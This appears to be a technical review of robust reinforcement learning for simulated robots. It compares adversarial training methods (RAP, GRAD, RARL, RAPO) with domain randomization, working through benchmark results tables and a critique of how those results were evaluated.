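In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) train a single agent against several adversaries. They explain the idea with a robot that walks east in a wind from the north or the south. If one deterministic adversary supplies the wind, the robot knows the wind's direction in every state and learns to lean against it. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall.

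Drawing one adversary per episode can produce a persistent wind, but adding randomness at each step doesn't. Suppose every gust pushes an uncorrected robot 1 cm sideways. After 100 gusts in the same direction it is 100 cm off course, while after 100 gusts in random directions it is typically about 10 cm off.

Their method, RAP, starts with $n$ adversaries whose weights are random. For each episode it draws one of them uniformly, and afterwards it updates the agent on all episodes and each adversary on its own. The objective is

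$$\max_\theta\min_{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nJ(\theta,\psi_i)=\max_\theta\min_\psi J(\theta,\psi).$$

The two sides are equal because each adversary appears in only one term, so every adversary that solves its own problem attains the same minimum. With exact optimisation, the agent therefore faces the same robust problem against a population as against a single adversary. A population does change training, because several starting points make it more likely that some adversary finds a serious weakness, and an agent that exploits one opponent can still lose to another.

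To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues let agents play against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained with three maintained their scores. This is good evidence that the single-adversary agents were exploitable, but weaker evidence that the three-adversary agents were robust. The adversaries from other runs weren't trained to attack them, and each score averages over three opponents, which can hide one bad result.

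Next they varied friction and the mass of the torso. The adversary's push was at most a quarter of the agent's, so it could not imitate many of these changes. The validation tests covered a grid of masses and frictions, while the holdout tests gave different body parts different frictions. Domain randomization, the last column, means training with randomly drawn masses and frictions and no adversary. It drew them from the same ranges as the validation tests. The scores are averages over ten seeds:

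| Body and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, holdout | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, holdout | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
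| Ant, holdout | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Using three adversaries instead of one nearly doubled the validation score on the Hopper, but using a population made almost no difference on the Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across bodies. This is true if we take the better population size for each body, but the improvement is large only on the Hopper.

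Domain randomization did best on the Hopper and the Ant. On the HalfCheetah it did about a third worse than training with no perturbations, even on the ranges it had trained on. The agent had learned to do well at low friction but lost much more return at other friction levels. When the range of friction factors changed from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. A population of adversaries therefore saves the designer from having to choose a range, but it doesn't outperform domain randomization over a well-chosen range.

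### How many adversaries?

On the Hopper holdout tests, the score rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined as more were added. The total amount of simulation stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population had less training. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the agent learns to exploit weak opponents, but they did not establish the cause of the decline.

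Drawing adversaries uniformly from a population can also leave the agent away from the robust optimum. In the game with loss $(x-y)^2$, two adversaries can be enough to keep the agent at the optimum, $x=\tfrac12$. With three, two may settle at 0 and one at 1. The agent then minimises its average loss at $x=\tfrac13$, and no player can gain from a small change. The agent's worst-case loss is $\tfrac49$ there, compared with $\tfrac14$ at the optimum.

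*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also uses a group of adversaries to approximate the inner problem, but it trains the agent on the average over only the worst $k$ of them. In the example with three adversaries, both $k=1$ and $k=2$ bring the agent back to ½. A small $k$ keeps weak adversaries from diluting the objective, but it can't help if none of the adversaries has found the worst disturbance.

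### Response oracles

RAP gives every adversary the same weight. Response-oracle methods calculate the weights and keep old policies from both sides:

1. Simulate every pairing of a stored agent with a stored adversary, and enter the returns in a table.
2. Solve the table as a one-shot game, which gives each side a mixed strategy over its stored policies.
3. Train a new agent against the adversaries' mixture, and a new adversary against the agents' mixture.
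4. Store the new policies and repeat until neither side gains from a new one.

McMahan and co-authors introduced this as the double oracle algorithm in 2003. Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), from 2017, uses reinforcement learning for the third step.

The matching game shows why it helps to keep old policies. Alternating best responses cycle forever there. In the table below, the players start from the same strategies as in that cycle, the adversary keeps its $p$ for a whole episode, and the agent has no memory:

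| Round | New policies | Agent's mixture | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | always action 1; $p=1$ | always action 1 | 0 |
| 1 | $p=0$ | always action 1 | 0 |
| 2 | always action 2 | ⅔ always action 1, ⅓ always action 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | each action half the time | 40% always action 1, 60% half-and-half | 0.800 |
| 4 | action 1 with probability 0.757 | 11% half-and-half, 89% the new policy | 0.841 |

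The guarantee approaches 0.845. It would stop at 0.667 if the agent could train only deterministic stationary policies, so a response oracle doesn't remove the difference between the two kinds of randomising.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, apply PSRO to robust training and call the result GRAD. They prove that it reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, there are finitely many actions, and every new policy is close enough to a best response. Until it does, at least one side must add a new deterministic policy in each round, and there are only finitely many of those.

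The proof gives no useful limit on training time, because even ten states, two actions and ten steps allow $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic ways to choose an action for each state and step. The proof also doesn't cover the simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. If the new adversary is a poor approximation of the best response, the loop can stop early and report an equilibrium even though a better adversary would do more damage.

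### Temporally coupled attacks

GRAD trains against attacks that change gradually. For an attack on the agent's actions, the disturbance $w_t$ has to satisfy

$$\|w_t\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|\le\bar\varepsilon.$$

Liang and colleagues justify this with the example of wind, which rarely reverses from one moment to the next. They usually set $\bar\varepsilon=\varepsilon/5$, so a full reversal takes ten steps. Once $\bar\varepsilon$ reaches $2\varepsilon$, the second condition has no effect. They define attacks on the agent's observations in the same way, but those attacks leave the transition kernel unchanged and so lie outside the robust MDP.

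Every coupled attack is also a permitted uncoupled attack, so the worst uncoupled attack does at least as much damage as the worst coupled one. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked an agent from WocaR-PPO, an earlier robust training method, its return rose as they loosened $\bar\varepsilon$ beyond 0.02. The less restricted attackers must have missed attacks that the restricted ones found. Liang and colleagues explain that a smaller search space makes strong, steady attacks easier to find. Coupled attacks are therefore worth trying in tests even when the real disturbance can change abruptly.

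They trained new attackers from scratch against each frozen agent and reported the median of ten training seeds, which is a stricter test than swapping opponents. Under coupled observation attacks, GRAD's average return was 45 percent higher than the strongest baseline's. Under action attacks on the Humanoid, its lead was 40 percent with coupling and 17 percent without. GRAD lost little return when there was no attack.

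Part of this lead may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million steps per body, while the baselines that alternate between agent and adversary trained for 2 to 10 million. For action attacks, the baselines were also designed for uncoupled disturbances. The experiments support GRAD as a complete method but don't isolate the effect of its mixture.

### Cost and diversity

Extra adversaries need not lengthen training. Vinitsky and colleagues process theirs in one batch and report no additional running time over a single adversary, although their machines ran out of memory at eleven. GRAD takes more computation because it trains a new policy for each side in every round and has to simulate a growing number of pairings, which reaches 400 with 20 policies on each side. M2TD3 needs much less computation for its candidates because it searches over fixed simulator parameters, so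 each candidate is just a few numbers.

A population is useful only while its members find different weaknesses. RAP has no term that rewards differences, so it relies on random starting weights and noisy gradients to keep its adversaries different. If a task has one dominant weakness, Vinitsky and colleagues expect all the adversaries to converge on it, which does no harm. But the adversaries may also converge because they all miss a second weakness, and RAP can't distinguish the two cases. GRAD has a better safeguard, because a duplicate policy gains nothing against the current mixture.

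Vinitsky and colleagues leave open whether populations help by approximating a mixed equilibrium or by making it more likely that one adversary is strong. They suggest giving a single adversary a random number as an extra input, so that one network could represent a whole distribution. The number would have to stay the same for the whole episode to produce a persistent north or south wind.

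## How do the trained policies do against perturbations they never met?

Policies trained against an adversary usually cope better than ordinary policies when the robot is altered. The advantage shrinks as the alterations grow, and RARL often does worse than simple domain randomization. A failure can have three causes. The altered robot may lie outside the adversary's reachable set, where the game guarantees nothing. Training may have missed the equilibrium. Or the adversary's search may have been too weak to expose the agent's weaknesses. Readers can often tell from published results whether the reachable set was too small, but they can rarely tell a missed equilibrium from a weak search.

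### RARL's original tests

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each of two methods, RARL and its underlying optimiser, TRPO, alone, using different random seeds. In the unchanged simulator, RARL had the higher mean return on four of the five tasks, and both methods solved the fifth, the pendulum. RARL's best policy beat TRPO's best by 7 percent on the HalfCheetah and 8 percent on the Walker2d, and trailed it by about 1 percent on the Swimmer and the Hopper.

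The best of 50 runs doesn't show how badly the others did, so Pinto and colleagues also sorted the policies by return and plotted the percentiles. RARL's curves were clearly better on the HalfCheetah, the Swimmer and the Hopper. A low percentile here is the return from an unlucky training seed in the normal simulator, not the return of one policy in a bad simulator.

Next they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies did better than the baseline, as expected, since the baseline had never been pushed in training. This is the only one of their tests whose disturbances were certainly in the reachable set. Attacking the baseline too was a useful control, because an attack that can't hurt an undefended policy is probably weak.

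The 2026 tests of RACER lack that control. On Cartpole-Balance, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reports a return of 497.8 for RARL under attack and 498.5 for soft actor-critic without an attack. RARL's policy may be very robust on this task, or the attacker may be weak. Attacking the soft actor-critic policy as well would have helped to show which explanation is right.

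In the last tests, Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum or the robot's torso, then the friction, and then both together for the Hopper and the HalfCheetah. RARL's average return fell less than the baseline's in most conditions. For the Hopper, the game's guarantee can't explain this, since a push on the foot can't in general reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. The result does support their hypothesis that training against pushes also helps when the mass or friction changes. But the plots show average returns, and the only baseline was trained without perturbations, so the tests don't show that training against a learned adversary works better than training with random pushes or random masses.

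Their stated target is also less strict than worst-case return. They want a high average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of possible models, and they use the adversary's force limit as a proxy for $\alpha$, but the method doesn't establish which fraction a given limit corresponds to.

### Twenty algorithms under 220 changes

RobustRLlib, the October 2026 benchmark from Chen and colleagues, provides the broadest current evidence. It compares 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Its 220 perturbation configurations are split evenly between algorithms that learn in a simulator and those that learn from recorded data. Chen and colleagues train each algorithm with five seeds, then freeze the policies and run each one for 20 episodes per condition.

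The returns are on a common scale. On the Hopper, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100, and ten points equal about 325 units of return. For the walking robots, the mildest changes multiply gravity, body shape or actuator strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe multiply them by 0.6 or 1.4.

Robust methods outscore standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. Both groups score lower as the changes grow, and the robust group loses about five points more. Its lead may not have shrunk as a proportion of the standard scores, since those fell too.

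These leads overstate what the robust training contributes, because they compare each method with the average of all six standard algorithms. When a robust method is built on a strong learner, part of its lead comes from that learner. For example, the methods that generate future trajectories from a learned model beat the standard average by 9.8 points, but they beat their own base learner by only 2.5 points (95 percent interval −0.3 to 4.9).

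RARL belongs to a family of methods that perturb the simulator during training. The family gains 6.6 points over its base learners, with an interval from 3.8 to 9.6. That figure averages the gain of RARL over PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm) and the gain of domain randomization over soft actor-critic, so it doesn't show how much RARL gained by itself. Comparing RARL directly with domain randomization in these results would also mix in the difference between PPO and soft actor-critic, and algorithms like soft actor-critic generally scored higher on the walking tasks.

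### Could RARL's adversary imitate these changes?

RobustRLlib limits RARL's adversary to a force of 5 newtons on the Hopper's foot. The Hopper's torso and thigh have masses of about 3.5 and 3.9 kilograms, so the mildest change in gravity, a 10 percent rise, adds 7.3 newtons to the weight of these two parts alone. While the robot is in the air, only outside forces can change the motion of its centre of mass, so a push of 5 newtons can't match even that change. Matching the most severe change would take at least 29 newtons.

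A push on the foot can't reproduce the effect of a weaker actuator at any force limit. The actuators act between the robot's own parts, so in mid-air they can't move its centre of mass, but any push on the foot does. A push that reproduced the new joint motion would therefore also move the whole body in a way that the weaker actuator would not.

So RARL has no guarantee against these changes in gravity and actuator strength. Any success on them comes from some side effect of training, as with the probabilistic action game. If it does badly, the reachable set was too small, but training may also have missed the equilibrium. RobustRLlib's results can't show whether it did, because they include no test in which a newly trained adversary pushes the frozen Hopper with up to 5 newtons.

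Domain randomization had a head start on the walking robots. Its training scaled gravity, body shape and actuator strength by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so the mildest test conditions were at the edge of that range and only the stronger ones were new.

### Declared targets and combined changes

Another 44 configurations each test one type of perturbation, mostly on the Hopper. Among the methods that learn in a simulator, domain randomization did best under changed dynamics, which it is designed for, but also under delays, which it never met in training. ATLA-SA, which trains against false observations, did best under false observations and disturbed actions. The perturbation a method is designed for is therefore a poor guide to where it performs well. ATLA-SA also gives the agent a memory of 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for RARL, so its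 adversary may explain only part of its performance.

Chen and colleagues then combined the changes. On the Hopper, they altered friction, mass and actuator strength, added noise to the torques, delayed every action by one or two steps, and pushed the torso at intervals with 119 newtons, 24 times the limit for RARL's adversary. They tested ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest method of each kind in the benchmark. RORL learns from recorded data and discourages abrupt changes in the policy. Both methods fell below half of their normal score. Delay alone reduced the score on the walking task by about two-thirds.

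A reachable set can include a heavier robot and a delayed robot without including a robot that is both. Here the reachable set is enough to explain the loss, since ATLA-SA's adversary alters only what the agent sees, not the robot's dynamics. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable, because it has no policy trained on the combined changes for comparison.

A policy can also earn a high average return while causing damage that the reward doesn't measure. In one test, a robot arm trained with domain randomization opened a drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes under unfamiliar physics, but it exceeded the permitted budget for joint strain in every episode. An arm trained with SPiDR, a method that adds a pessimistic safety constraint, opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the budget in 84 percent of episodes.

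Many robustness tests use only perturbations that the policy already met in training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, actions and dynamics, but its tests of robust algorithms also apply the disturbance during training. Even so, OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, lost much of its return when gravity and wind varied on the Ant or when the Hopper's torso and foot changed length. The tests did not include RARL.

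One experiment with ordinary PPO added random noise to the HalfCheetah's observations or actions, either during and after training or only after it. The return fell in both cases, and faster when the noise was new. In another experiment, a language model chose false observations for the Ant. These did more harm than uniform noise from the same range, so a test with random noise can miss much of the possible damage.

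### RARL and domain randomization on the same learner

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compared RARL and domain randomization using the same base learner, TD3, with the same network design and 5 million training steps. Each robot had three uncertain parameters, such as friction and the masses of body parts. RARL's adversary could reset these parameters at every step, while domain randomization drew them at random for each episode. The tests used a grid of fixed parameter values, with ten seeds and five episodes per seed. Scores are normalized so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. The last column gives RARL's unnormalized return against its own training adversary.

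| Robot | Worst case, RARL | Worst case, random parameters | Average, RARL | Average, random parameters | RARL against its own adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 1.65 | 2,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.13 | 1.07 | −1.30 | 2.31 | −74 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 0.86 | −0.99 | 2.08 | 1,040 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 98,400 |
| Walker | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 3,450 |
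| Mean | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.30 | 1.68 | |

(The means equal those in the earlier table on slowly changing parameters, so the two tables are not independent evidence.)

Domain randomization has a higher average than RARL on every robot, but the worst cases are less one-sided. If we treat the reported spreads as standard deviations over the ten seeds, domain randomization's worst case is clearly better on the HalfCheetah and the Walker, RARL's is clearly better on the Ant, and the differences on the other two robots are within the noise. (The paper's text names the robots the other way round, but its table is unambiguous.) RARL's worst case is better than plain TD3's on every robot, at least nominally, but its average is lower than TD3's on three of the five.

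The adversary could produce every model on the grid by holding the three parameters still, so the reachable set was not too small and the coverage rule applies. One possible cause is that the adversary could also do things no fixed robot does, such as changing the friction in mid-stride, so even a perfect solution of that game might be too cautious for the grid. The other is that training failed to solve the game.

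On HalfCheetah, RARL's adversary seems to have been too strong. The agent earned almost nothing against it and did much worse than plain TD3 on average over the fixed models. If the agent had only overfitted to this adversary, it would normally have done well against it. But the results would be the same if the game was winnable and the agent failed to learn how to win.

The Walker is different, because its agent earned 3,450 against its own adversary. Comparing that score with the policy's return on each fixed model in the grid, in ordinary units, would help locate the weakness. If any model brings the return below 3,450, the adversary's search was weak, because it missed an attack it could have made by holding the parameters fixed. If none does, the adversary was at least as damaging as every fixed model on the grid, and the weakness lies in how the agent learned or in the game itself.

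Two other results are relevant to the cause but do not settle it. The speed limit on the parameters, described earlier, raised RARL's mean worst-case score. The limit removes unrealistic disturbances and also makes the opponent easier to learn against, so the improvement is consistent with both explanations. Tanabe and colleagues attribute RARL's deficit against M2TD3 to the optimisation, since they regard the two methods as having the same objective. The objectives are only partly the same, because their version of RARL lets the adversary choose new parameters in each state, so the policy trains against a larger set of disturbances than in M2TD3.

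*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) replaces M2TD3's moving opponent with a series of ordinary learning problems, and searches between them for the fixed model that hurts the policy most. A version that searched on a plain grid improved on M2TD3's normalised worst-case score by a factor of 2.04 on average, although the method struggled on the Ant. Both methods guard against the same fixed models, so the reachable set can't explain the gap. A better inner search probably contributed, but the new method also changes how the agent learns, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

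Zouitine and colleagues also tested the noisy action game, in which the adversary shifts the agent's actions. Its policies scored −0.58 both in the worst case and on average, worse than plain TD3, even though they earned about 11,000 on the HalfCheetah against their own adversary. The adversary's reachable set was clearly too small. The Ant's torso could be up to nine times as heavy as normal, and even for a simple body moving along a line, the adversary would need a 44 percent share of the action to imitate that. It could not imitate a change in friction exactly with any share.

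### Robust adversarial policy optimization

A method from April 2026 tries to avoid the search for a damaging opponent. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, start from an (s,a)-rectangular set that contains every kernel close to a nominal one. Closeness means that the relative entropy $D$ between the two distributions of the next state is at most $\epsilon$. For such a set, the adversary's whole choice reduces to a single number $\eta$:

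$$\min_{p:\,D(p\|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]\;=\;\max_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the nominal distribution and $V$ is the value of the next state. Suppose two next states, worth 0 and 10, are equally likely. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the adversary can raise the probability of the state worth 0 from 0.50 to about 0.72, which lowers the expected value from 5 to 2.8. The formula gives the same answer at $\eta\approx0.094$.

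The method, RAPO, has two parts:

1. A network predicts $\eta$ for the current state, and the right-hand side of the formula replaces the ordinary estimate of the future in the critic's training target.
2. Training draws on an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters. RAPO gives simulator $k$ a weight proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is its original weight and $h_k$ is the value the critic expects after one step in it. Harmful simulators therefore count for more, and a second limit on relative entropy keeps the weights from collapsing onto one of them.

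The algorithm still has to do some searching for $\eta$. Every $\eta$ gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the bound is exact only at the best $\eta$. The network's loss favours a low training target and therefore an $\eta$ that is too small, so the algorithm uses bisection to bring $\eta$ back to the permitted budget.

The set also excludes robots outside the range of RAPO's ensemble, so RAPO's guarantee doesn't extend to them. A kernel within a finite relative entropy of $\hat p$ can only reweight next states that $\hat p$ already produces. In a deterministic simulator there is only one such state, which is why RAPO needs the ensemble. A robot heavier than any in the ensemble generally moves to a state that no member reaches, so its relative entropy is infinite.

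Kim and Sreenath tested policies on a simulated Walker2d, multiplying mass, inertia, friction or motor torque by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, one at a time, with five seeds. They treated factors from 0.8 to 1.2 as familiar. Outside that range, plain PPO collapsed, domain randomization declined more slowly, RARL was unstable, and RAPO kept most of its return. Removing either part of RAPO made it less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline.

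The second test was a drone carrying a load on a flexible cable. In familiar conditions the load weighed at most 0.25 kilograms and the cable was at most half a metre long. The unfamiliar conditions doubled both maximums, along with the ranges of the random forces and torques. EPOpt, in the table below, trains on the worst fraction of randomly drawn models:

| Method | Crashes, unfamiliar | Tracking error, unfamiliar (cm) | Tracking error, familiar (cm) |
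|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |

RARL improved on plain PPO but crashed about twice as often as domain randomization. The errors cover only the episodes without a crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they are. The crash rates are also imprecise. According to the paper, they come from 20 episodes, although 12 and 16 percent of 20 are not whole numbers. In 20 episodes, the gap between RARL and domain randomization is less than three crashes, and a method with no crashes could still have a true crash rate of up to about 14 percent.

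RAPO's guarantee can't explain its large lead in tracking error, because the test conditions lie outside the set the guarantee covers. More likely, emphasising difficult simulators during training taught the policy something that also works beyond them. RARL's policy may have crashed because the adversary's forces couldn't imitate a longer cable, or because training missed the equilibrium. The crashes alone don't show which. Freezing the policy and training new adversaries against it with the original force limit would help to tell. If the policy withstood thorough attacks, the adversary's inability to imitate a longer cable would be the more likely cause.
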